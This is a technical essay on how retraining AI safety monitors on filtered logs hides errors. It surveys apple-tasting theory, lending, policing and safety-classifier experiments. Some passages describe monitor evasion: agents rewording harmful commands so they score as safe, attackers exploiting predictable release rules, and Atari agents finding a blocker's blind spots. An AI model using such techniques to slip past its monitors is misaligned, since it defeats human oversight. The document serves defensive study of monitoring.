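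Many learning methods change a model only in response to errors in the training data. A strict monitor may make no errors on the commands it allows, in which case these methods would leave it unchanged, even if half of its blocks were mistakes.

Their lending example uses FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, on a scale from 300 to 820. A new bank needs 70% of its loans repaid to make a profit. At first it lends only to people who score above some cutoff. It then fits a model to their repayments and lends to anyone the model gives at least a 70% chance of repaying. When the starting cutoff was 650 or more, the final rule was essentially useless no matter how much data the bank collected. Lower cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal rules, but they don't remove the problem, because the bank still learns nothing about anyone below the cutoff.

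The proposed solution is an "exploring" policy, which deliberately creates overlap by giving every kind of case some chance of acceptance. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data from any exploring policy are enough, in principle, to find rules arbitrarily close to the best one. The proof uses the standard weighting for overlap, which requires that the decision-maker used no unrecorded information. Exploration doesn't require randomizing every decision, and accepting every hundredth case that would otherwise be rejected could also work.

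Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on how long the rule will be in use. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* analyzes this for a single kind of case with an unknown chance of success. The decision-maker's belief consists of the number of outcomes seen and the number of successes among them, and neither count changes once the decision-maker stops accepting cases. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, stopping for good can be optimal, even though it may lock in a false belief. The best policy is then lenient at first, when one more outcome could still change the decision, and becomes more demanding as outcomes accumulate. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy keeps accepting with some probability regardless of the current belief, because a limited number of tests has no effect on an endless average but wrongly rejecting cases forever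 lowers it. An operator therefore has less reason to test a monitor's blocks if the monitor will be replaced within months than if later monitors will inherit those blocks.

### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have studied how many mistakes a learner must make under these conditions since *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) named the problem. A learner sees T apples one at a time and either eats each one or throws it away. Eating a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by eating it. For a monitor, eating an apple means letting a command run, a rotten apple is a harmful command, and throwing away a good apple is a false alarm.

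Suppose exactly one of infinitely many apple varieties is good. A learner who is told whether each apple was good, even if it threw the apple away, can make at most one mistake by throwing everything away until it learns that it has discarded the good variety. A learner who is told only about the apples it eats must sometimes eat one it believes is rotten. Otherwise an opponent could offer the good variety in every round, and the learner would throw it away every time. If instead exactly one variety is rotten, this learner can eat everything until it meets that variety, and so makes at most one mistake.

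Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main bound that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long proved. Take a learner that, when it always hears the answer, eats at most M₊ rotten apples and throws away at most M₋ good ones. One can convert it into a randomized apple taster whose expected number of mistakes is at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The square root comes from a trade-off between eating rotten apples and throwing away good ones. Suppose that, with probability p, the learner eats an apple it would otherwise discard. Over T rounds, it eats at most pT rotten apples this way. Each of the M₋ wrong beliefs lasts until the learner tastes a good apple it would have discarded, which takes 1/p tries on average, so the learner throws away about M₋ / p good apples. The sum pT + M₋ / p is smallest when p = √(M₋ / T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋).

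With 100,000 apples and M₋ = 10, the best p is 1%. The learner then makes up to 2,000 mistakes on top of M₊, half of them rotten apples eaten as tests. If it were told the truth about every apple, it would make at most 10 of these additional mistakes. A matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid growth of this order in hard cases. The rate of mistakes still falls as the number of apples grows. With ten million apples, the best p is 0.1%, and the limit on additional mistakes is 20,000, which is 0.2% of the apples, compared with 2% before.

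These figures treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is clearly wrong for a monitor. If letting a harmful command through is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the same calculation for 100,000 cases gives p = 0.1%. The learner then lets through up to 100 harmful commands as tests and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones by mistake. The best release rate falls only with the square root of this ratio, so it reaches zero only if the harm has no upper limit, which some operators may feel is true of certain commands.

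How the number of mistakes grows with T depends on the set of candidate rules, one of which is assumed to be always right. Raman and colleagues show that the number can only stay constant, grow like √T, or grow in proportion to T. If the set is finite, the learner can keep the number constant by accepting whenever at least one surviving candidate would accept, because every mistake then eliminates a candidate. With 100 candidates it makes at most 99 mistakes, all of them accepting rotten apples. This guarantee is weak for a modern monitor, which has an enormous number of possible parameter settings.

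When no candidate is always right, theorists measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best candidate in hindsight. Raman and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly like √T in the worst case, where T is the number of cases. Their algorithm takes a weighted vote among N candidates but accepts each case with probability at least √(ln N / 2T). For 100 candidates and 100,000 cases, this minimum probability is about 0.5% and the regret is at most about 2,000.

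The deliberate acceptances needn't be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) studies learners that follow a fixed rule, and their bound is worse than that of randomized learners by a factor of about √(log T). The analysis assumes that the opponent knows the learner's algorithm and can therefore simulate a deterministic learner in advance. For a monitor with real attackers, this predictability matters more than the worse bound, because someone who knows that every hundredth blocked command is let through can arrange for a harmful command to be the hundredth.

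In these models, someone else chooses the order of the cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose it, as a company chooses which applicants to interview next. This adds a fourth possible growth rate to the other three, one no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. Suppose every command below some unknown score is harmless and every command above it is harmful. A learner who chooses the order can start at the lowest score, work upward and stop at the first harmful command, making one mistake. An opponent who controls the order can keep offering scores from the range that is still undecided, and the mistakes can then grow in proportion to the number of cases.

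A monitor making live decisions can't use this result because the agent, not the monitor, determines the order of the commands. Blocked commands awaiting human review fit the model fairly well, and a "rotten apple" among them takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. But the clean dividing line is unrealistic, and with noisy labels the growth returns to roughly the square root of the number of cases, even when the learner chooses the order.

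### Forgetting what the old monitor caught

A gap in the log can also make the next monitor too lenient. Suppose the old monitor blocks every command that uploads a secret key, and these make up 700 of the 800 harmful commands it catches. The log of executed actions then contains no key uploads. Suppose it contains 3,000 ordinary uploads, 3 of which did harm. A monitor trained on that log estimates the risk of an upload at 0.1% and may well allow key uploads.

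If the operator replaces the old monitor with the retrained one, up to 700 harms that the old monitor would have blocked occur in the next 100,000 proposals. These harms appear in the log if somebody notices them, and a third monitor trained on that log learns to block key uploads again. The third monitor's own log is then free of these harms, so a fourth monitor trained on it may not learn to block them. The payments company Stripe had a similar problem with its fraud models.

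Whether retraining causes forgetting or persistent wrong blocks depends on how the learner treats cases it has no data on. If it keeps its predecessor's decisions in those cases, it preserves all the old blocks, right and wrong, whereas if it generalizes from similar allowed commands, it drops blocks of both kinds. The log provides no basis for choosing between the two.

Keeping old logs helps once the harm has appeared in one of them. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish retraining on the latest round alone from retraining on all earlier rounds together. Only the latest-round method loses the 700 key uploads that the second monitor let through. Pooling the logs can't recover examples of harm that every monitor so far has blocked.

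Sometimes the warning changes the outcome, which makes the record misleading as well as incomplete. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* mentions a model that predicts a disease, leading to early treatment that prevents it. The data then show a high-risk patient who stayed healthy. Likewise, a user who sees a warning might take the secret key out of a folder before approving the upload. If the log records only the command and the harmless result, that entry trains the next monitor to ignore the warning sign.

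### Information that the new monitor lacks

The old monitor may have used information that the new one doesn't receive. Suppose the old monitor looks up where each git push sends its code, while a simpler replacement reads only the text of the command. The replacement can't distinguish between 2,000 pushes that have the same text. Half of them go to public destinations and have a 10% risk of leaking something, and half go to private ones and have a 1% risk. The old monitor blocks the public half.

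| | Proposed | Harmful if run | Ran | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public destination | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Private destination | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| What the new monitor sees | 2,000 | 110 (5.5%) | 1,000 | 10 (1%) |

The new monitor learns a risk of 1% for such pushes, but the true risk is 5.5%. If it blocks anything it rates above 5%, it will let all 2,000 through when it should block them all. A test on held-out parts of the same log would also give 1%, because the old monitor filtered those parts too.

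The 1% figure is correct for pushes that have already passed the old monitor, so it causes no problem if the operator keeps that monitor running and adds the new one behind it. Forgetting is also harmless in this setup. Both cause damage only when the operator removes the old monitor, which filtered the data.

There is no such bias when both monitors use the same inputs. If the old monitor decides from the features x alone, blocking can't separate the harmful from the harmless among commands with the same x. In the notation of Kilbertus and colleagues, the share of the log with features x and outcome y is proportional to

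P(y | x) × P(allowed | x) × P(x)

The filter affects only the middle factor, which determines how often each x appears. Wherever the log has data, the harm rate given x is the same in the log as in the world. A replacement monitor that could also see the destination would correctly learn a 1% harm rate for private pushes, but would have no outcomes to learn from for public ones.

To predict the public ones as well, it needs a well-specified model, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters matches the true risk at every x. If the allowed commands vary enough to determine those parameters, the fitted model is also right about the blocked commands. As with Schultzberg's product gate, though, the log can't confirm this.

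### One retraining step, as wrong as possible

When the model is too simple for the truth, filtering can do great damage even if both monitors use the same inputs. Proposition 3.1 of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves this with an example that has only two kinds of case. In terms of loans, 90% of applicants have x = −1, 10% have x = 1, and every applicant would repay. The bank's model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and some limit B. It gives each applicant a chance of repaying of

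1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

and the bank lends if this is at least 50%. Since the chances for the two kinds of applicant always add up to 100%, the model can't express the fact that everybody repays.

With outcomes for all applicants, the average training loss is 0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)). It rises with θ throughout the allowed range, so θ = 0 minimizes it. The model then gives every applicant a 50% chance, and the bank lends to all of them.

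Suppose the bank starts with any θ above 0. It lends only to applicants with x = 1, and all of them repay. On these data the loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so one round of retraining moves θ to B, and further rounds leave it there. This is the opposite end of the parameter range from the right answer. If B is 5, the model now gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay.

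This is an extreme case. A model with a separate estimate for each kind of applicant wouldn't necessarily make this error, but it would have no data on 90% of the applicants, so its estimate for them would depend on the default its designers chose. Large monitors are less rigid than this one-parameter model, but they also share parameters across different kinds of command. A milder version of the error seems likely whenever fitting the allowed commands well requires fitting the blocked ones poorly.

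The paper's remedy keeps the rejected cases in the training data and assumes nearly the worst about them. Let α(x) be the true chance of a positive outcome, and suppose the decision-maker knows that it lies between l(x) and u(x). Accepted cases contribute their ordinary loss ℓ. A rejected case contributes

ℓ(x, 0) + log(e^(l(x)Δ) + e^(u(x)Δ)), where Δ = ℓ(x, 1) − ℓ(x, 0)

The true expected loss is ℓ(x, 0) + α(x)Δ, which is largest at one end of the interval. The expression with the logarithm is a smooth approximation of that maximum and is never below it, so the new objective never understates the loss.

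For a logistic model, the paper bounds the distance between one robust retraining step and the step that full labels would have produced. The distance is at most a constant times the average interval width, u − l, over all cases, with accepted cases counted as zero. If a monitor blocks 2% of proposals and the operator knows nothing about them, their intervals have width 1 and the average is 0.02. If the operator can narrow each of those intervals to 0.3, the average falls to 0.006. A lender that rejects most applicants gets a much weaker guarantee. When harm is rare, the blocked 2% can contain 80% of the harmful proposals, so even 0.02 is less reassuring than it looks.

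The bound holds only if the intervals contain the true risk. An interval from 0 to 1 always does, but narrowing it requires a constant L that limits how fast the risk can change between similar cases. For example, if commands scoring just under 0.5 do harm 5% of the time and L is 1, the risk is at most 15% at a score of 0.6 and at most 45% at 0.9. Under a fixed threshold, L can't be estimated from the accepted cases, because the risk may change faster among the rejected cases. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimate L from a small set of applicants accepted at random. The bound also requires the loss to be strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). This is true of simple regularized models but not of neural networks, which most AI monitors are. Finally, the theorems assume unlimited data.

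In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the robust method came closer than its rivals to the model that full labels would have produced. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did about as badly as training on accepted applicants alone. A "doubly robust" estimator, a standard correction that depends on overlap, diverged. Setting L 50% too high increased the robust method's remaining distance to the full-label model from 0.21 to 0.28. Setting L 50% too low reduced that distance to 0.16, but the intervals may then exclude the true values, and the guarantee no longer holds.

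### The agent changes in response

The two-point example keeps the population fixed, but in practice an agent may reword a refused command, and its developer may train it on episodes in which the monitor intervened. In the theory of performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, each deployed model produces its own population. Whenever retraining changes the model, the population it was trained on changes too.

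The main result gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles on one model. Let ε measure how much the population shifts when the model changes, β how strongly the data affect training, and γ how sharply the loss curves. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, the distance to the final model at least halves every round. If it is 1 or more, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, and retraining may oscillate or diverge. The final model is called performatively stable because it is the best one for the population it produces, though another model might produce a better population.

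The theorem assumes labels for everyone. With selective labels and the robust method, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows that the model eventually stays within κ / (1 − εβ/γ) of the stable point, where κ is the largest error a single step can make. This bound is twice κ when εβ/γ is 0.5 and ten times κ when it is 0.9. A responsive population therefore magnifies the errors due to missing labels. The paper proves only that the model stays within this distance, not that it converges.

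Calibration depends on how the agent responds. If it learns to propose fewer dangerous commands, the mix of commands changes, but a command with given features can be as risky as before, in which case the old scores remain accurate. If it learns to phrase dangerous commands so that they score lower, a given score no longer corresponds to the same risk. Suppose 1,000 commands scored about 0.3 and 10 of them were harmful. The agent then rewords 100 harmful commands that used to score 0.9 so that they also score 0.3. The harm rate at that score rises from 1% to 10%, and a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 now lets through 100 harmful commands that it would have blocked before.

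These commands run, so this error, unlike a wrong block, can show up in the log if someone investigates the outcomes. But an operator who retrains on a year of pooled data to prevent forgetting would dilute that signal.

The theory fits AI agents poorly in two ways. The convergence result requires a small change in the monitor to cause only a small change in the population. But an agent usually reacts to whether a command is blocked or allowed, and a tiny shift in a threshold can reverse that decision for many commands at once. The theory also assumes that the population depends only on the deployed monitor. When a developer replaces the agent's language model, the proposals change for reasons unrelated to the monitor, and any progress toward a stable point may be lost.

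### Labels only where someone looks

Outcome labels exist only for what the monitor lets through, whereas review labels often exist only for what it flags. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes retraining in the second setting, for software that sends police to the areas where past records show the most crime.

The model is an urn of red and black balls, one color for each of two areas. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the area of that color. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same color. Each color's share of the balls is the system's current estimate of that area's share of crime, and also the chance of a patrol there.

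If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely. If it starts with 600 red and 400 black, the split will probably stay near 60 to 40 forever, even though the areas are identical. Any difference in crime rates makes the outcome worse. With rates of 10% and 11%, the 11% area's share of patrols approaches 100%, because each visit there adds slightly more balls on average, which leads to more visits and still more balls.

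Crime reports from residents weaken the effect because they don't depend on patrols. In one version of the model, reports and patrol discoveries count equally, and both match the true crime rates. If those rates are 5% and 20%, the quieter area has a fifth of the crime, but the model gives it only about 13% of the patrols.

The correction discards crimes that police discover in an area at the same rate that they patrol it. If police go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. When the true crime rates are equal, both areas then contribute equally to the record, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The system can instead keep every record and weight it by one over the chance of a patrol, which wastes less data. Reports from residents need no such correction. In simulations of two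 areas based on drug-use estimates for Oakland, California, one area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn model assigned it 100%, and the corrected one settled near the right figure. Filtering the input of PredPol, a commercial system, also moved its predictions to around the correct level, though they remained noisy.

A security team that assigns reviewers based on where they found harm before could develop the same loop. If file deletions yielded slightly more confirmed harm than uploads last month, reviewers look at more deletions, confirm more harm there, and train the next monitor to flag deletions. Uploads seem safe because reviewers check so few of them.

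The team could use the same correction, but it works only if discovered and reported incidents follow the true rates, an assumption that Ensign and colleagues call crucial. If reviewers recognize harmful deletions easily but miss half of the harmful uploads, the corrected record still understates the uploads by half. The correction also needs overlap, which is missing if reviewers reach only the highest-scoring alerts.

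## Simulations and experiments in which every outcome is known

Researchers can prove that a filtered log hides errors, but their proofs rarely establish how large the errors get or how long they last. They can measure both if they know every outcome. They start with complete records, hide the ones a filter would have hidden, analyze the rest as an operator would, and compare their results with the full records.

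The weakness of this design is that the experimenter usually decides how the world changes. A method that copes with a simulated attack may still fail against attacks the experimenter didn't think of. A failure in these experiments, particularly under mild conditions, is therefore stronger evidence than a success.

### Two months of complete records

Ordinary operation occasionally produces a complete record of outcomes. *SAYER* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studies a system in Microsoft's Azure cloud that deals with unresponsive machines. The system waits between one and ten minutes for a machine to recover, then reboots it if it hasn't. Rebooting can take more than ten minutes. The waiting time acts as a filter, because if the system reboots a machine after three minutes, nobody learns whether it would have recovered in the fourth. A ten-minute wait shows what would have happened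 with any shorter wait.

For its first two months the system always waited ten minutes. Lécuyer and colleagues made a second version of that record, hiding whatever a later, more optimized policy would have left unrecorded, and used both versions to estimate the cost of a new policy. The complete record gave almost the right cost even from small samples. The filtered record overstated it by 9%, and more data made the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth. The error could have led the team to reject a good policy.

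Both versions describe the same machines in the same months, so only the hidden outcomes can explain the gap. This is probably the cleanest demonstration of the problem on real data, but the 9% figure can't be used to predict results for monitors. Azure's filtered log still contained partial information about the outcome for every machine, whereas a monitor's log has no outcome for a blocked command. The method also assumes that one decision doesn't affect later ones, which is false when an agent rewords a blocked command and tries again.

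A monitor's operator could collect a similar record by letting a new monitor score commands for two months without blocking any. Azure could accept the delays needed for its record because an unnecessary wait lasts only a few minutes. As of 2021, the system still waited the full ten minutes in 35% of cases to keep collecting complete records.

### A break that the visible cases barely show

The Azure comparison holds conditions fixed, but Schultzberg simulated what happens to his gate for product changes when they shift. The gate ships a change without a live test if the change does well enough on an offline eval, with a guarantee that at most 10% of shipped changes will be harmful. Each simulated period, or epoch, brings 150 candidate changes, of which the gate ships about 19.

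From epoch seven, he changes the simulation so that once the true eval gain exceeds 2 percentage points, a higher gain means a lower real benefit. This imitates reward hacking, in which a score improves but what it is supposed to measure does not. The distribution of eval gains stays the same, so anyone watching only the scores would not notice the change.

About 5.6% of shipped changes are harmful before the break. From then until the simulation ends, 31% are harmful, or about 6 of the 19 changes in each epoch. The team still measures the real effects of changes with middling eval gains, because the gate sends those to a live test, and noise in the eval puts some of the affected changes in this group. But a statistical detector applied to the tested changes finds the break in only 1.7% of runs. It raises a false alarm before the break in 4.7% of runs, so an alarm is very weak evidence that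 a break has occurred.

If the team also runs live tests on a random 40% of the changes the gate ships, the detector flags the break in 96% of runs, at a median of 3.5 epochs after the break starts. Detection takes roughly 27 audits, and about 20 harmful changes ship in the meantime.

The team's response to the audits also matters. If it goes back to testing every change once the detector raises an alarm, 23 harmful changes ship per run after the break, compared with 59 without audits. If it instead adds the audit results to its data and refits the gate, 31 harmful changes ship, but they make up 36% of all the changes shipped, a worse rate than without audits. Refitting relies on some threshold still working, and after this break none does, because the chance of harm is 21% even at the most favorable eval gain. Similarly, if an agent's harmful commands came to look just like its harmless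 ones, audit labels would reveal the problem to the monitor's operator, who still couldn't solve it by choosing a new threshold.

The 96% figure depends on the break being sudden and large, and a smaller one would take more audits to find. The 1.7% figure is harder to dismiss. Schultzberg's theorem guarantees that some breaks are undetectable without audits, and in the simulation a fairly natural break was nearly as hard to detect, even though it left traces in the visible data.

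A gate can also be wrong from the first day. In another of his simulations, nothing changes over time, but one candidate in five comes from a second group in which the eval predicts real effects poorly. The team estimates the overall correlation between eval results and real effects almost correctly, at 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the true value is 0.33. Yet 26% of the changes that pass the gate are harmful. A monitor that uses one threshold for both file edits and network requests could have the same fault, even if its overall fit is good.

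### Four hundred rounds of lending

Schultzberg's unaudited gate retrains only on the cases it selected for testing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* examines this kind of retraining over a longer period, in the simulated lending market described above. The starting distribution of credit scores comes from real FICO data, and the repayments are simulated. After each round, scores rise for applicants who are more likely than not to repay and fall for the others, by an amount that depends on the bank's prediction.

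Because the researchers generated every repayment, they could train a reference model on all applicants and compare it with models that never saw the rejected ones. Two plausible remedies failed, and the setup helps explain why. The first pooled the three latest rounds of accepted applicants, but similar models had filtered all three, so pooling mostly added more of the same kind of applicant. The second, the doubly robust estimator, needs overlap, which a fixed threshold rules out. The researchers therefore used the model's predicted chance of repayment in place of the chance of a recorded outcome, and the method diverged. This result is a reason for caution about applying the standard formula to a monitor's log, but it doesn't test the estimator under the conditions it was designed for.

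The robust method did better because its intervals narrowed over the rounds. By the end, it put the rejected applicants' average chance of repaying between about 16% and 24%. The constant L, which limits how fast that chance can change between similar applicants, was 0.15 in the simulation. When the researchers estimated a cautious upper limit for L from randomly accepted applicants, they got 0.46 with 200 applicants, 0.29 with 2,000 and 0.21 with 10,000. With the estimate from 2,000, the final model's distance from the reference model was 0.36 instead of 0.21, but its average loss rose by only 0.001. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* ranks the methods partly by this distance, and the tiny change in loss suggests that distance can exaggerate practical differences.

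The success also depends on similar cases having similar risks. Someone whose credit score is slightly lower is only slightly less likely to repay, so accepted applicants are informative about rejected ones just below the cutoff. But changing one folder name in a command can make a routine cleanup delete a database, so an operator who inferred the risk of blocked commands from similar allowed ones could get intervals that are narrow and wrong.

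### When a warning changes the outcome

When a lender rejects an applicant, no one learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. A hospital model's warning can instead change the outcome, for example by prompting early treatment that prevents the predicted illness. The outcome is still recorded, so a check for missing labels would not detect the problem.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this for models that predict death and acute kidney injury in intensive care, using records of 130,000 admissions at two health systems. According to HealthDay (2023), the model that predicts death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after retraining. Specificity is the share of surviving patients the model correctly leaves unflagged, so the retrained model raised more false alarms.

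The researchers also tested what happens when hospitals introduce several models, either one after another or at once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models may impair each other as well as themselves. For example, an alert about kidney failure can save a patient who would otherwise have died, which changes the data a mortality model learns from. AI agents often run behind several safeguards too, so one safeguard's warnings can distort the data another learns from.

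The patients in this study were real, but the doctors' responses to the models were simulated, so the size of the loss depends on assumptions about how often doctors act and how much their actions help. The direction of the problem seems more certain. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected. For a monitor, this would mean logging each warning, who saw it and what they changed afterwards. The log would let the operator separate altered cases from ordinary ones, though it wouldn't show what would have happened without the warning.

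### A gate that never fired

Experiments on AI systems are more recent and less common. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, tested a gate inside a very small language model (25.7 million parameters) that answers made-up questions about cause and effect. On some questions, a misleading correlation pulls the model toward a wrong answer. The gate reads the model's activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers, and is meant to trigger a correction only on those questions. Xun fixed the thresholds and the criteria for success before collecting the test data.

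The gate raised no false alarms in calibration. In the test, it fired on none of the 2,400 answers that needed correction and on 6.9% to 7.3% of the answers that didn't, which exceeded the permitted 2%. It had learned to recognize the particular problem cases in the calibration set, and the ones in the test looked different.

Other checks did not detect the failure. One criterion required that the correction not damage ordinary answers, and the system passed it easily. Xun at first concluded that the correction disturbed the model without helping, and learned only from the records of individual answers that the system had made no corrections on the questions that needed them. Xun therefore recommends counting how often a gate fires on the cases it is meant to catch. Xun could do this because the questions had known answers, but a monitor's operator usually can't do it with live traffic, where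 zero blocks could also mean that the agent proposed nothing harmful.

The calibration was weaker than Xun's description of it as perfect suggests. The calibration set contained 40 artificial worlds, only nine of which needed correction, and the gate detected only half of the problem cases in its validation data. The 2,400 test answers came from only 50 worlds, so they represent far fewer than 2,400 independent failures. The gate also triggers an edit to a model's activations rather than blocking an action, but the experiment is still a useful analogy. A gate calibrated on a few old examples of harm can have a false-alarm rate of zero and still miss every new example, and filtering tends to leave an operator with only a few old examples.

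### Repairing a safety classifier under simulated attack

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a way to detect and repair such a failure. They added two small models to Llama-Guard-3, a classifier that labels exchanges between a user and a chatbot as safe or unsafe. The added models use the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that its verdict is wrong. One handles "safe" verdicts and the other "unsafe" ones, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. If an error seems more likely than not, the system reverses the verdict. On one dataset, this caught about 35% of the unsafe exchanges that the classifier had passed and lowered the share of harmless exchanges blocked from 4.1% to 2.6%.

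The same estimates can reveal a change in the traffic without new labels. The system raises an alarm if it rates more of the classifier's "safe" verdicts as doubtful than usual. Counting blocks wouldn't work here because the count excludes harm that the classifier misses.

To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu held ten categories of harm out of the training of the added models, then introduced each one into the traffic. Its share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after roughly 400 exchanges from the new category had arrived. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic. A standard statistical test on the classifier's own scores detected the new category in all 100 runs too, slightly later, at 13.4%, but with no false alarms in 90 clean runs, so the more elaborate method isn't clearly better at detection.

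After an alarm, the operator labels a batch of recent exchanges and retrains the added models. With at most 1,500 labels per episode, the retrained monitor came within 5 percentage points of the earlier standard for both misses and false alarms in 79 of 100 episodes, usually with 600 labels or fewer. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79, and the median change in recall across the 79 was 1.4 points, well within the measurement error. Some of these episodes may have passed because the monitor had little wrong with it before retraining. Thirteen episodes failed even when the researchers used every label they had.

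The most relevant result for a filtered log comes from five longer trials, each with several campaigns in a row. After every successful repair, the system adds the latest attack to what it treats as normal traffic. In the longest trial, attack material eventually made up more than half of this traffic. In two of the five trials, a new campaign eventually raised no alarm. Because audits followed only from alarms, the operator then got no labels and could not confirm that the new material was harmless. A small random audit that doesn't depend on an alarm would at least provide some labels.

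These experiments avoid the missing-outcome problem because a judge can read a blocked exchange as easily as an allowed one. The judge was another language model, which agreed fairly well but not perfectly with human labels. The "attacks" were unfamiliar categories of harm from existing datasets, which the researchers added one at a time on a fixed schedule and did not adjust after seeing what the classifier blocked. The 100 detections in 100 runs are therefore evidence that the alarm detects new topics, but little evidence that it would detect an opponent who looks for whatever it misses.

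### An agent that found the blocker's mistakes

An older experiment did include an agent that changed in response to its monitor. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained AI agents to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn points. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would have caused a "catastrophe". The person's decisions were then used to train an image classifier called the Blocker, which took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

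The researchers defined the catastrophes themselves:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker prevented all of them in the two games where a catastrophe is easy to recognize. In Road Runner, where an agent can die in many ways, it cut the death rate by a factor of 50, to about 100 deaths per million frames. The agent found situations that the Blocker misclassified. Saunders and colleagues point out that the Blocker's task differs from ordinary classification because the agent keeps learning, and so keeps producing situations unlike those in the training data.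 They suggest having the person return to label more data as this happens.

The training data were much better than a filtered log. The person judged every action for 4.5 hours, blocked or not, so there were no selective labels in that period. Afterwards, every death that the Blocker failed to prevent was visible in the game. The researchers also chose only catastrophes that could be averted at the last moment, which excludes damage that builds up over many harmless-looking steps. Even with better data and an easier task than a coding agent's monitor has, the Blocker was imperfect, and the researchers estimated that reaching the necessary reliability in other Atari games would take years of human labor.

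Agents in a comparison group received large penalties for catastrophes, but nobody blocked them after the initial period. They never stopped causing catastrophes entirely. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that avoids catastrophes for long enough forgets how bad they are and has to cause one to relearn it. A long record without catastrophes under a monitor is therefore poor evidence that the agent has become safe by itself.

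A related problem arises in robotics. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers for a small drone behind a filter that replaces unsafe movements with safe ones. The filter prevents accidents during training, but they warn that the controller may depend on it and perform badly without it. One remedy is to penalize the controller whenever the filter corrects it. Their filter calculates safe movements from a model of the drone's physics instead of learning from a log, so gaps in a log can't affect it. No comparable model exists for what a shell command might do to a company.

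More recent robotics work lets the intervening model change too. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned intervention agent decides when to take over from a robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control, and it keeps learning as the robot learns. A person can still take over from both. Continued learning addresses the weakness of a Blocker that is trained once and never updated, but the intervention agent learns from episodes that its own interventions have shaped.

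## Letting a random share of blocked actions through

An operator can find out how often a monitor's blocks are mistaken by letting some of the blocked actions run. In randomized release, the monitor scores every action as usual, but the operator allows a known, randomly chosen share of the actions it would have blocked. This restores overlap, meaning that actions at every score have some chance of running, so the operator needs no assumption about how harm changes with the score. However, some of the released actions do harm.

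### Weighting the released actions

In the running example, the monitor blocks 2,000 of 100,000 proposed actions, and 800 of the blocked actions are harmful. Suppose the operator releases each blocked action with 5% probability. About 100 of them run, and about 40 do harm. Because the release rate is one in twenty, each released action represents 20 blocked ones, so the operator estimates that 40 × 20 = 800 of the blocked actions were harmful. With the 200 known harms among the allowed actions, estimated recall is 800 / 1,000, or 80%.

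Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. The propensity p is an action's chance of getting a label. With y = 1 for a harmful action and y = 0 for a harmless one, the estimate is

harmful blocks = sum of y / p over the released actions

A harmful blocked action adds 1/p to this sum with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as p is correct and never zero.

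The estimate from a single experiment can still be off by chance, because the draw might release 34 harmful actions or 46. The standard error is √(800 × 0.95 / 0.05), or about 123 harmful blocks, which puts recall at 80% give or take 2.5 points. The operator can lower the standard error to about 95 by basing the estimate on the number of actions the draw actually released. If that number is 110, each released action stands for 2,000 / 110, or about 18 blocks.

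Precision costs harm, at a worsening rate:

| Release rate | Harmful actions executed | Standard error of harmful blocks | Approximate 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | – | 0% to 91% (worst-case bounds) |
| 1% | 8 | 281 | 55% to 87% |
| 5% | 40 | 123 | 74% to 84% |
| 20% | 160 | 57 | 77% to 82% |

The first eight harmful actions reduce uncertainty more than the next 152 do. These figures assume that the operator knows about the 200 harms among the allowed actions. Otherwise, the operator has to estimate that number from random audits of allowed actions, which adds further error.

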